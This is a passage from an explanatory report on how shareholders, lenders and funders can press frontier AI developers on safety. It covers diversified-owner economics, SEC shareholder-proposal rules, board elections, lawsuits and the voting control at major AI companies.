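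The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They argued that Milton Friedman's view, that companies should make money and leave shareholders to spend it on good causes, works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. For example, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings would do better to stop a retailer selling high-capacity gun magazines than to donate the profits to gun control. Hart and Zingales therefore proposed that shareholders vote on such policies. Their argument applies well to an AI catastrophe, since no donation could reverse one.

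The financial case also leaves out savers' own risk of death, which doesn't appear in a portfolio. US transport officials value preventing one death at around $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, cutting one person's risk of death by a percentage point is worth about $130,000, which is more than many Americans have saved for retirement. The official figure is based on much smaller risks, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that savers have far more at stake than their savings.

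### Where the diversified-owner argument weakens

The fund gains $0.52 billion only if it owns 1% of whatever the disaster destroys. It does not own people's lives, future wages or public services, and it may hold little in poorer countries. The measure is worth its cost to the fund as long as at least $800 billion of the $5 trillion in damage falls on assets of which it owns 1%. That leaves a good margin, but a more expensive measure could easily eliminate it. Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) raises a similar problem for climate change, where much of the damage would fall outside index funds' portfolios.

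A diversified owner also shares in the benefits of AI. If the measure delayed a model that would have earned other companies $50 billion, the fund would lose another $0.5 billion, and the measure would no longer pay. Whether diversified owners should want caution therefore depends on both the size of the disaster and what a delay costs the rest of the economy.

Asset managers have weaker reasons to act than the people whose money they invest. Clients compare a manager's returns with its rivals' returns, and a safer developer would benefit every diversified fund, including those that did nothing. The manager also keeps very little of the gain. At a fee of 0.1% a year, the fund's net expected gain of $0.42 billion would bring in about $420,000 in extra fees a year, perhaps enough to employ one or two people. A manager that had bet heavily on AI shares would do worse than its rivals if the developer's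 share price fell.

The law is another obstacle. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a diversified shareholder argued that Meta's directors had breached their duties by maximising Meta's value at the expense of his other investments. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company. Shareholders may still vote with their other holdings in mind, but the board does not have to run the company for the benefit of those holdings.

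Asset managers have a related difficulty because they run many funds. A manager that voted for a measure that lowered an AI developer's value might help the clients in its broad index fund but hurt those in its technology fund, and it owes a duty to both. The trustees of a single diversified pension fund are in a better position, since they can judge a vote by its effect on the whole portfolio.

Founders may control a company's votes, but they often have most of their wealth in that company, so the benefit to a diversified portfolio means little to them. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They may well care about safety for other reasons, but an investor could not rely on the portfolio argument to persuade them.

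### Slowing down alone

Even if all its owners want caution, a developer that slows down may lose customers and researchers to a competitor, which may take the same risks. In the example above, suppose the developer's caution cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, but the business it loses raises the chance of a disaster elsewhere by 0.9 points. The total risk then falls by only 0.1 points, and the fund's expected saving drops to about $0.05 billion, half of what it pays.

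A fund that also holds shares in a company's rivals would lose less if business shifted to them, and could press all the companies at once. But it has no shareholder influence over developers whose shares it doesn't hold, and some developers are private or Chinese. Agreements between companies to slow down may also be unlawful. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

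Amodei proposes "pacing", by which he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and having outside evaluators confirm that they do. Anthropic has committed on its own to giving such evaluators access much like an employee's. But Amodei's other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments, require others to take part. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying the same, that the company will host the evaluators but the rest of the pacing has to be industry-wide.

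Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. In his September essay, Amodei named this process as a main reason to slow down and wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". If Mowshowitz's reading is right, an investor who asked Anthropic alone to stop pursuing it would be asking the company to do something it expects would make it lose to its rivals.

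Anthropic had made a similar case earlier. It filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published an article about slowing AI development three days later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might be good for the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In the article, Anthropic also warned that a developer that carried on while others paused might take the lead, and that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to a Chinese news report by 杨, *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因*.

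Developers can use the argument about rivals to excuse almost anything, since each can point to the others. Anthropic has a rule that makes this excuse harder to use but still allows it. Sharma notes that its chief executive and another senior officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risks rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, must both approve.

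AI companies can take some precautions that slow them down, even under competition. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. A stolen model would be a direct loss to Anthropic and would help its competitors, so shareholders had good reason to accept that delay. They have much less reason to accept a delay that mainly protects people outside the company.

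Safe practices can also spread from one developer to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says the companies then became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when the safer company leads the field, though leading also speeds the field up.

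This mechanism should favour practices that staff and customers like, and slower progress may not be one of them. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down worried some of their startup customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) regards the race for market share and investors' cash as likely to produce the worst outcomes, and doubts that the industry should police itself. His objection is a reason to prefer binding rules for every developer over pressure on individual ones.

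### Do markets price catastrophic AI at all?

If investors expected AI to transform or destroy the economy, the expectation should show up in market prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for it in January 2023, in a post called *AGI and the EMH*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) They used real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. A standard textbook formula shows the reasoning:

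*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If safe AI raised growth to 10%, people would expect to be much richer later and would save less now, so the rate would rise to 11%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise the rate from 3% to 8%, because people would see less point in saving.

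The 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Amodei's report that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 makes the second explanation more plausible than it was in 2023, but doesn't settle the matter.

Share prices are harder to interpret because safe AI would raise profits but could also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a risk of catastrophe would lower prices. In a separate appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow and colleagues explain why they did not rely on share prices.

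Later work has cast doubt on interest rates as well. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) presents the objection that economic growth can take different forms. If AI makes future goods much better, rather than just more plentiful, a dollar may buy more happiness later than it does now. People would then save more, and rates could fall.

Two models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, predict opposite effects of AI on interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect control of AI labour to go to whoever is already wealthy when it arrives, so they compete to save beforehand. Short-term interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In a later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%,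 yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If both results are possible, a low interest rate is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

Investors may also have little to gain from estimating the probability of a catastrophe accurately. Someone who bets on a catastrophe can profit only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the money. Analysts have much better reasons to estimate next quarter's revenue. A commenter on the appendix by Chow and colleagues pointed out that financial firms will not pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

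Anthropic's stock market debut was at least consistent with this. Its prospectus warned of existential risk, yet its shares opened 34% above the $83 offer price on 19 November 2026. Buyers may have decided that the likely profits outweighed the danger. But extinction would make every company's shares worthless, so an investor could fully believe the warning and still see no financial reason to prefer another company's shares.

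## What channels do investors have, and which are being closed?

If private talks with an AI developer fail, investors can turn to public letters, votes, board contests and lawsuits, or they can sell their shares. Most of these channels let investors persuade or embarrass a company but give them little power to force it to act. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are all US companies, and since early 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and several states have narrowed what shareholders in US companies can do.

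### Private talks

Any shareholder can write to a company, but the company does not have to agree to anything or even reply. Directors and executives mostly make time for large shareholders. The main cost of engagement is staff. Engine No. 1, the hedge fund that won seats on Exxon's board, had 28 employees, and *Shareholder activism* guesses from this that 10 to 15 people could run many engagements.

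US law also limits what managers can reveal in these meetings. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that gives an investor material information must generally publish it too, unless the investor agrees to keep it confidential. An investor who agrees normally cannot trade the shares until the information is public. A fund that asks how often models escape from test environments may therefore hear only what the company has already published.

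In February 2025 the SEC's staff made private talks riskier for the largest investors. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a company must report the stake. Passive investors can file a short form, Schedule 13G, while those who seek to influence control must file the much more detailed Schedule 13D and keep it up to date. Under the new guidance, an investor who "exerts pressure on management" could lose the right to the short form. A fund can explain its views and how they affect its votes without this counting as pressure, but telling a company that it will vote against the directors unless they adopt a particular policy could count.

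BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. They own more than 5% of many companies, so losing the short form would mean a lot of paperwork. They also run many of the diversified funds that, in theory, gain most from caution about AI. They can still ask an AI developer about safety, but they now risk losing the short form if they link the question to a vote.

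### Joint letters and coalitions

Investors can sign a letter together or divide companies among themselves, with one fund leading the talks at each. This requires little from each investor and shows managers that the concern is widespread, but a joint letter has no more legal force than a private one. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious and other investors, has worked this way for decades.

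One legal risk of acting together is that investors who agree to act jointly on their shares can count as a single "group". If the group owns more than 5%, it must report as one large investor would. Investors do not normally form a group merely by discussing a company or making the same recommendation to it.

Antitrust law is the bigger worry. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the managers had used their shares in competing coal producers, and their membership of climate coalitions, to reduce coal output and raise coal prices. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

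The states' theory would fit some AI safety campaigns well. If investors who owned shares in several developers asked all of them to delay their next models, a plaintiff could call that a restriction of supply. Asking each developer to accept outside audits would be legally much safer, since an audit does not directly limit what a company sells. The legal risk is greatest for the kind of industry-wide pressure that would keep a careful company from losing ground to its rivals.

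### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal puts a request to a vote of all the shareholders. SEC Rule 14a-8, whose predecessor dates from 1942, requires US public companies to include qualifying proposals in their proxy statements. Without the rule, a shareholder would have to pay to send voting papers to all the others.

To qualify, a shareholder must have held one of the following:

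- at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years
- at least $15,000 for two years
- at least $25,000 for one year

Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, could not file a proposal until November 2027. Someone who bought $2,000 of shares that day would have to wait until November 2029.

A pension fund that wants a listed AI developer to report on how it contains its models during testing may submit one proposal of no more than 500 words, including the supporting argument. The fund must file at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, so by 21 December 2026 if the company sent that statement out on 20 April 2026. It must also offer times to meet with the company. If the paperwork is defective, the company has 14 days to object, and the fund then has 14 days to correct it.

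The company may then try to exclude the proposal. The rule gives 13 grounds, including that the company has already done what the proposal asks and that the request concerns "ordinary business", which managers should decide. Shareholders can avoid the ordinary-business exclusion by raising a significant policy issue, provided they do not try to micromanage the company. In January 2024, for example, the SEC's staff refused to let Apple and Disney rely on this ground to exclude proposals about their use of AI.

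If the company wants to exclude the fund's proposal, it must notify the SEC at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement, or by 30 January in this example. Until November 2025, the SEC's staff would usually reply. In a "no-action" letter, the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. *Your Vote, Their Permission* (Wilson, 2026) reports that managers sought such letters for about 40% of proposals and got them roughly 73% of the time. Together, these figures suggest that about 29% of all proposals were blocked at this stage.

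Many other proposals never reach a vote because the company offers a concession, such as a promise to publish part of the report, and the shareholder withdraws. Shareholders often file with such a deal as their aim, because it gives them something definite and spares the company an embarrassing vote. If the company breaks its promise, the shareholder's main remedy is to file again the following year, so these deals depend partly on the rule remaining in force.

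If neither side gives way, the company prints the proposal with its own argument against it. Nearly all proposals are "precatory", meaning they only recommend, so a board can lawfully ignore even one that wins a majority, though directors who do so risk losing votes at their own elections. A proposal can return within three years of a vote only if it won at least 5% support when shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% when they have voted twice, and 25% when they have voted three times or more.

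### The SEC stops refereeing

The SEC first made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. In Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, issued in February 2025, its staff said they would consider whether a policy issue was significant to the particular company. Under the 2021 policy it replaced, a proposal could survive if the issue mattered to society at large, even if its link to the company was weak. The change hurts a proposal about AI at a supermarket chain much more than one at a frontier developer, where AI safety is hard to separate from the business.

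In November 2025 the SEC staff withdrew from most disputes over shareholder proposals for the coming season. If a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the staff would send a letter of no objection on that statement alone. Caroline Crenshaw, the only commissioner to dissent, called this a "hall pass" for companies. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering requests altogether, saying it needed to concentrate on reviewing companies' filings, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026).

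Large investors objected early. Mahoney (2026) wrote *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* for the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5 trillion. Sisson and Neervoort (2026) wrote *Letter in Response to SEC Changes to the Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal* for a global network led by investors responsible for more than $90 trillion. ICCR and As You Sow, another shareholder advocacy group, sued the SEC in March 2026, arguing that it should have consulted the public first. After the August announcement, ICCR complained in its *Statement on the SEC’s Decision to Discontinue Responding to No-Action Requests* (2026) that companies and investors were now in "uncharted waters".

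Companies did not exclude more proposals after the partial retreat. By mid-June 2026, 66% of known proposals had reached the ballot, compared with 59% a year earlier, according to a law firm's count cited in *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals* (Hunter, 2026). Shareholders filed six lawsuits over exclusions after the retreat, and five ended well for them. The staff's letters may have been more useful to companies than they realised, since without one they had to defend an exclusion in court. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, complained in July that companies were "lackadaisical" about excluding proposals.

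Those numbers are less reassuring for small shareholders. Writing to the SEC's staff cost little, but a federal lawsuit can cost far more than the $2,000 stake that qualifies someone to file a shareholder proposal. Unlike a large pension fund, an individual usually can't credibly threaten to sue.

### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Whether a company had to print a shareholder's proposal would then depend on state law and, where state law allows, on the company's governing documents.

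The SEC's main reason is legal. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency. Congress let the SEC regulate how companies ask for proxies, but the SEC now holds that the power to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on belongs to the states. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) says the plan is "not an attempt by the Commission to silence shareholders". He expects states to compete for companies by writing sensible rules of their own, which he says the federal rule has discouraged.

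The agency adds that shareholders now use the rule for unintended purposes, and that some of the original reasons for it have weakened. It estimates that abolition would save companies roughly $49,000 per proposal, or about $39.6 million a year in total, which is less than Anthropic alone takes in every six hours.

The legal argument has some basis. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights because the agency could regulate the voting process but not the division of power within a company. Wilson, who runs a UK firm that advises investors on voting and strongly opposes the SEC's retreat, concedes that much of the SEC's work on corporate governance has never fit easily within its legal authority. The dispute is over whether Rule 14a-8 regulates process, by ensuring that shareholders know what they will be asked to vote on, or substance, by determining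 what they may ask for.

Objectors reply that most states have no workable replacement. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) collects their arguments for meetings with members of Congress. McRitchie, who brought the failed diversified-owner case against Meta's directors, points out that boards can often change a company's bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a board could write the rules for proposals that criticise it. He also objects that the SEC put a dollar value on the rule's costs but not on its benefits, and cites research in which governance proposals that passed came with a 1.3% rise in the share price. That finding is a fair answer to the SEC's accounting, but it covers only governance proposals that passed, and is little evidence of the value of requesting an AI safety report.

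The rule has support on both sides of politics. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed proposals at seven large companies in 2025 and sued Airbnb for excluding one, Wilson notes. Yet it publicly supports the executive order that told the SEC to consider abolishing the rule. ESG Dive reported in July that shareholder groups had delivered petitions with more than 32,000 signatures in favour of keeping it.

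Comments closed on 20 November. The SEC had not held a final vote by 1 December, when McRitchie wrote that one could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. Vacancies at the agency need not delay the vote. McRitchie (2026), in *SEC Quorum Rule*, reports that the SEC changed its rules in September, without public comment, to let a single commissioner act as the full Commission. Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say a lawsuit might delay abolition.

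In February, Manesh (2026) warned in *Shareholder Advocates Are Fighting the Wrong Battle on Rule 14a-8* that investors were treating the SEC's withdrawal as a temporary aberration when it was part of a deliberate course. The September proposal largely confirmed this. Investors planning an AI safety campaign for 2028 would be unwise to assume that Rule 14a-8 will still exist.

### Votes that management casts for silent shareholders

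Even without Rule 14a-8, a shareholder could raise a proposal at the annual meeting and send out voting papers for it. Two labour unions did this in 2024 at Warrior Met Coal, a US mining company. They sent their own papers to holders of at least half the shares, enough to carry their five proposals. This effectively forced the company to list the proposals on its own voting card as well, because otherwise it could not have used the votes shareholders entrusted to it to vote against them (Ising, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*).

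The SEC proposes to remove this pressure by changing Rule 14a-4(c). A company could then leave a proposal off its card and still cast its shareholders' votes against it, even if the proposer had sent proxy materials to every shareholder. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the company would have to describe the proposal briefly in its proxy statement, say how it intended to vote, and give shareholders a box on the card to tick if they wanted to withhold their votes, though a single box could cover any number of proposals.

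Atkins presents the box as a gain for shareholders, because those who return the company's card currently cannot opt out when management has this power. But many people will not notice the box, and so will not tick it. Suppose holders of 40% of the votes return the card without ticking it, and half of them would have supported the proposal if the card had let them vote on it. Management could cast all 40% against. Professional investors would probably notice the box, so the change matters most at companies with many individual shareholders.

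In a separate proposal the same day, the SEC moved to end the notices that large shareholders file on its public database when they campaign for votes without collecting proxies themselves. These shareholders could still publish their arguments elsewhere, but fewer investors might see them.

### What state law would put in its place

A 2025 Texas law lets eligible companies refuse any shareholder proposal, other than a nomination to the board, unless its backers have held $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the total, for at least six months. They must also solicit shareholders with at least 67% of the voting power. A large pension fund can easily meet the $1 million requirement, but soliciting holders of two-thirds of the votes would be much harder at a company the size of SpaceX, which is based in Texas.

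Delaware matters more, because most US public companies are incorporated there, but Ising and colleagues consider its law on proposals unsettled. In October 2025 Atkins suggested that non-binding proposals might not be a proper subject for a vote under Delaware law, citing an article by a Delaware lawyer, Kyle Pinder. Wilson estimates that this reading would eliminate about 98% of proposals. Pinder then told investors that he had argued only that state law does not create a right to such proposals, not that Delaware prohibits them. Companies seem to have had doubts too, since none asked the SEC's staff to rule on exclusions under state law during the 2025–26 season, although the staff still offered to do so.

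Binding proposals have a different problem, which is that they can conflict with directors' fiduciary duty. In 2008 Delaware's Supreme Court considered a bylaw that would have made a company, CA, repay the expenses of certain shareholders who ran rival candidates for its board. The court held that shareholders could vote on such a bylaw, but that this one would be unlawful because it might force directors to spend money in breach of that duty. A bylaw that banned a developer from releasing certain models would probably fail for the same reason. One that required a board committee to review each release first would have a better chance, because the directors would still make the decision.

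Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" as states rewrite their laws, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Managers usually choose where a company is incorporated, so a state that wants their business has a reason to please them.

Other countries place the right to file proposals in company law, which a regulator cannot withdraw. The table compares the main requirements.

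| Where | Stake needed to file a proposal | Source of the right |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Rule 14a-8 | $2,000 for three years, or more for a shorter period | Federal securities regulation |
| Texas companies that opt in | $1 million or 3% for six months, plus soliciting 67% of the votes | State law and company documents |
| United Kingdom | 5% of the votes, or 100 shareholders with an average of £100 of paid-up share capital each | Company law |
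| European Union | Set by each country, at no more than 5% | National company law, under an EU directive |
| Canada, federal companies | C$2,000 or 1% for six months | Company law |

Wilson concludes that the US right to file shareholder resolutions is unusually fragile. It is also unusually cheap to use. Filing in the UK takes either a 5% stake, which would cost $50 billion at a company worth $1 trillion, or 100 small shareholders acting together. A UK resolution can bind the board if it wins 75% of the vote. German shareholders can normally vote only on matters that the law assigns to them, which excludes most questions about how managers run the business. The UK and German rules don't apply to US developers.

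### Voting against directors

Shareholders can also vote against the directors they hold responsible, such as members of a committee that oversees risk. This requires only deciding how to vote, and a public campaign for such votes costs far less than running a rival candidate. Hunter expects more of these campaigns if proposals become harder to file.

Under Delaware's default rule, a board candidate with no opponent needs only one vote to win. Many large companies have replaced this rule with a majority standard, often after shareholders proposed one. A director who falls short must then usually offer to resign, but the board can refuse the resignation. Still, few directors like being publicly rebuked, so even a small drop in support can get a board's attention, especially if investors explain their votes.

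Many funds rely on proxy advisers, firms that research the questions on the ballot and recommend how to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis dominate the business. A recommendation from either can move a lot of votes, so both have attracted political pressure. President Trump's December 2025 executive order targeted the advisers as well as Rule 14a-8. Texas passed a law requiring advisers to disclose when their advice rests on non-financial considerations, but in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against the two firms.

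The proxy advice business was already changing. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would tailor its voting advice to each client instead of offering a single house recommendation. JPMorgan's asset management arm decided to stop using proxy advisers for US votes and use its own AI tool instead. AI safety campaigners may therefore have to persuade many investors separately, whereas one favourable recommendation might once have won over most of them.

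### Running rival candidates for the board

Replacing directors is the strongest power shareholders have. *Shareholder activism* argues that the threat of being replaced may influence directors more than a boycott does, since they care more about losing their seats than about a fall in profits.

Anyone who owns a share can run candidates for the board if they can pay for the campaign. Since 2022 the company and the challenger have both had to list all the candidates on their voting cards, so shareholders can choose some from each side. The challenger must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The campaign at Exxon cost far more than the average contest, and one at a giant technology company probably would too.

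Hundreds of companies also offer "proxy access", which lets shareholders put a few board candidates on the company's own proxy card and avoids much of the expense. Shareholders typically need to have held 3% of the shares for three years. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, that means $45 billion of shares, so only the largest investors, or a group of large ones, could use it. None of this helps much where a founder controls most of the votes.

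### Company records and lawsuits

A shareholder in a Delaware company can demand to see its internal records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and can ask a court to order their release. The shareholder doesn't need a minimum stake but does need some credible evidence of wrongdoing. Since March 2025 Delaware has largely limited such demands to formal documents such as board minutes and papers presented to directors. These could still show whether and when an AI developer's board had heard about a containment failure, but they are much less likely to include engineers' messages about it.

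Records like these can support a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for overseeing food safety. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, pension funds used internal records to bring a similar case over aircraft safety. In a 2021 settlement, insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million and the company agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience.

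These cases are a promising model for AI safety, because containing a frontier model seems at least as central to its developer as safe ice cream is to Blue Bell. But the duty is easy to satisfy. A board that never discussed the danger could be liable, but probably not one that received regular reports, considered them and decided to take the risk. The suits also come after the harm, which is too late for the worst risks.

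Shareholders who lost money because a company misled them can sue for damages on their own behalf, as Alphabet's shareholders did over Google+. Shareholder lawsuits are also becoming harder to bring. Since September 2025, the SEC has been willing to let companies go public with a clause requiring private arbitration of such claims for damages. Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a stake of up to 3% before bringing a derivative suit, and it has restricted their access to company emails and other informal records.

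### Selling or staying

Any investor can sell their shares without permission, but they then lose their vote. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Hart, Zingales and the economist Eleonora Broccardo, compares selling with staying to vote in a model where companies can pay to avoid harming outsiders and some investors care at least slightly about other people.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $50 billion to prevent $150 billion of harm. A shareholder with $10,000 of its shares would bear $500 of the cost, while society would gain $100 billion overall. They would vote for the measure if they valued a dollar of benefit to society at more than five billionths of a dollar of their own money. If most shareholders value it that much, the measure passes. *Shareholder activism* compares this to a matched donation, since the shareholder gives up $500 only if all the others pay their share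 too.

Selling works much less well in the model. Managers who want a high share price would pay for the measure only if the sales pushed the price down by more than 5%. But a lower price attracts buyers who do not mind the harm, and their purchases push the price back up. Selling is the better strategy only where most investors are purely selfish, because they would vote the measure down. Even then, selling does not generally produce the best outcome.

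The model gives shareholders more power than they usually have. It treats their vote as binding, whereas most real proposals are advisory, and it includes no founder with a majority of the votes. Where a founder has control, the argument for keeping the shares depends on persuasion. Selling them looks no better, since its effect on the share price is just as small.

### Investors who supply new money

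Investors have more leverage when a company needs their money. Someone who funds a private developer directly can negotiate a seat on the board, regular information or a veto over certain decisions, and enforce the contract in court. SoftBank's 2025 agreement to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI let it cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The condition had nothing to do with safety, but an investor could in principle make part of its money depend on an outside safety audit.

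Investors have the most leverage before they invest, and it belongs mainly to the few who lead a funding round. If several others are eager to invest without conditions, a popular developer can choose them instead. Smaller investors can at least ask questions before investing. The company may decline to answer, but a deliberately false answer to a material question could be securities fraud, even at a private company.

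Lenders have a different interest in safety from shareholders, because they receive only the agreed interest if a gamble succeeds but can lose the whole loan if it fails. In the earlier example, hurrying gave a company a 90% chance of a higher value and a 10% chance of ruin, and its shareholders would gain on average. But a bank that had lent it $10 billion for a year at 6% would expect to get back $9.54 billion if the company hurried and $10.6 billion if it did not.

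A lender can write conditions, called covenants, into a loan. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand early repayment, which makes a covenant far more forceful than a shareholder vote. Covenants mostly concern debts, cash and sales of assets, so a lender that wanted one on AI safety would have to negotiate it and find a way to check that the borrower was complying. Some companies already have loans whose interest rate depends on environmental targets, but the adjustment is often only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan, an adjustment of 0.05 percentage points comes to $5 million a year, less than the likely cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

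## Who holds the votes at the companies that build frontier AI?

Many of these channels depend on a vote, so their effectiveness depends on who holds the votes. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, so they can defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder. OpenAI's outside investors don't elect its directors.

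### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own most of the Class B shares, and together they held about 52% of the votes, according to Alphabet's 2025 filings. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed.

Meta has a similar structure, but Mark Zuckerberg alone controls it. In 2025 he held about 61% of the votes while owning roughly 13% of the shares, so he could outvote all other shareholders combined.

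Such dual-class structures have become much more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41% of US IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. This may be partly because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. Either way, investors have had little financial reason to refuse such shares.

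### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together hold about a fifth of Microsoft, mostly for clients of their index funds. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has around 9% of its votes. A safety proposal could in principle win a majority at either company.

Amazon and Google build their own AI models and also own large stakes in other developers, but those stakes give them little voting power. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the IPO and Google owned 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon also agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, but later fundraising has diluted that stake.

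An Amazon shareholder who won a vote on AI safety therefore couldn't make Amazon vote for safety at Anthropic. Amazon could still press Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and several of its suppliers are also shareholders. Zinner explains that the suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but adds that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. Suppliers mainly want Anthropic to buy more computing, so they are unlikely to push for slower development.

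### SpaceX and the Chinese developers

SpaceX merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Elon Musk held about 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its equity, according to earlier filings with the US communications regulator. The merger and the listing changed these figures but left him with a large majority of the votes. If SpaceX used the Texas law that requires a shareholder making a proposal to solicit holders of 67% of the votes, the shareholder would have to solicit Musk.

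Foreign investors have little influence over the leading Chinese developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of its senior managers can nominate a majority of the board. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private, and Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, which he founded.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business but appoints and removes all of its directors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The investors who own most of the equity therefore have no say in who sits on the board.

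The foundation also has direct power over safety through its Safety and Security Committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from an internal group.

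Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, which may make them reluctant to use this power. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such people "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but cannot vote there.

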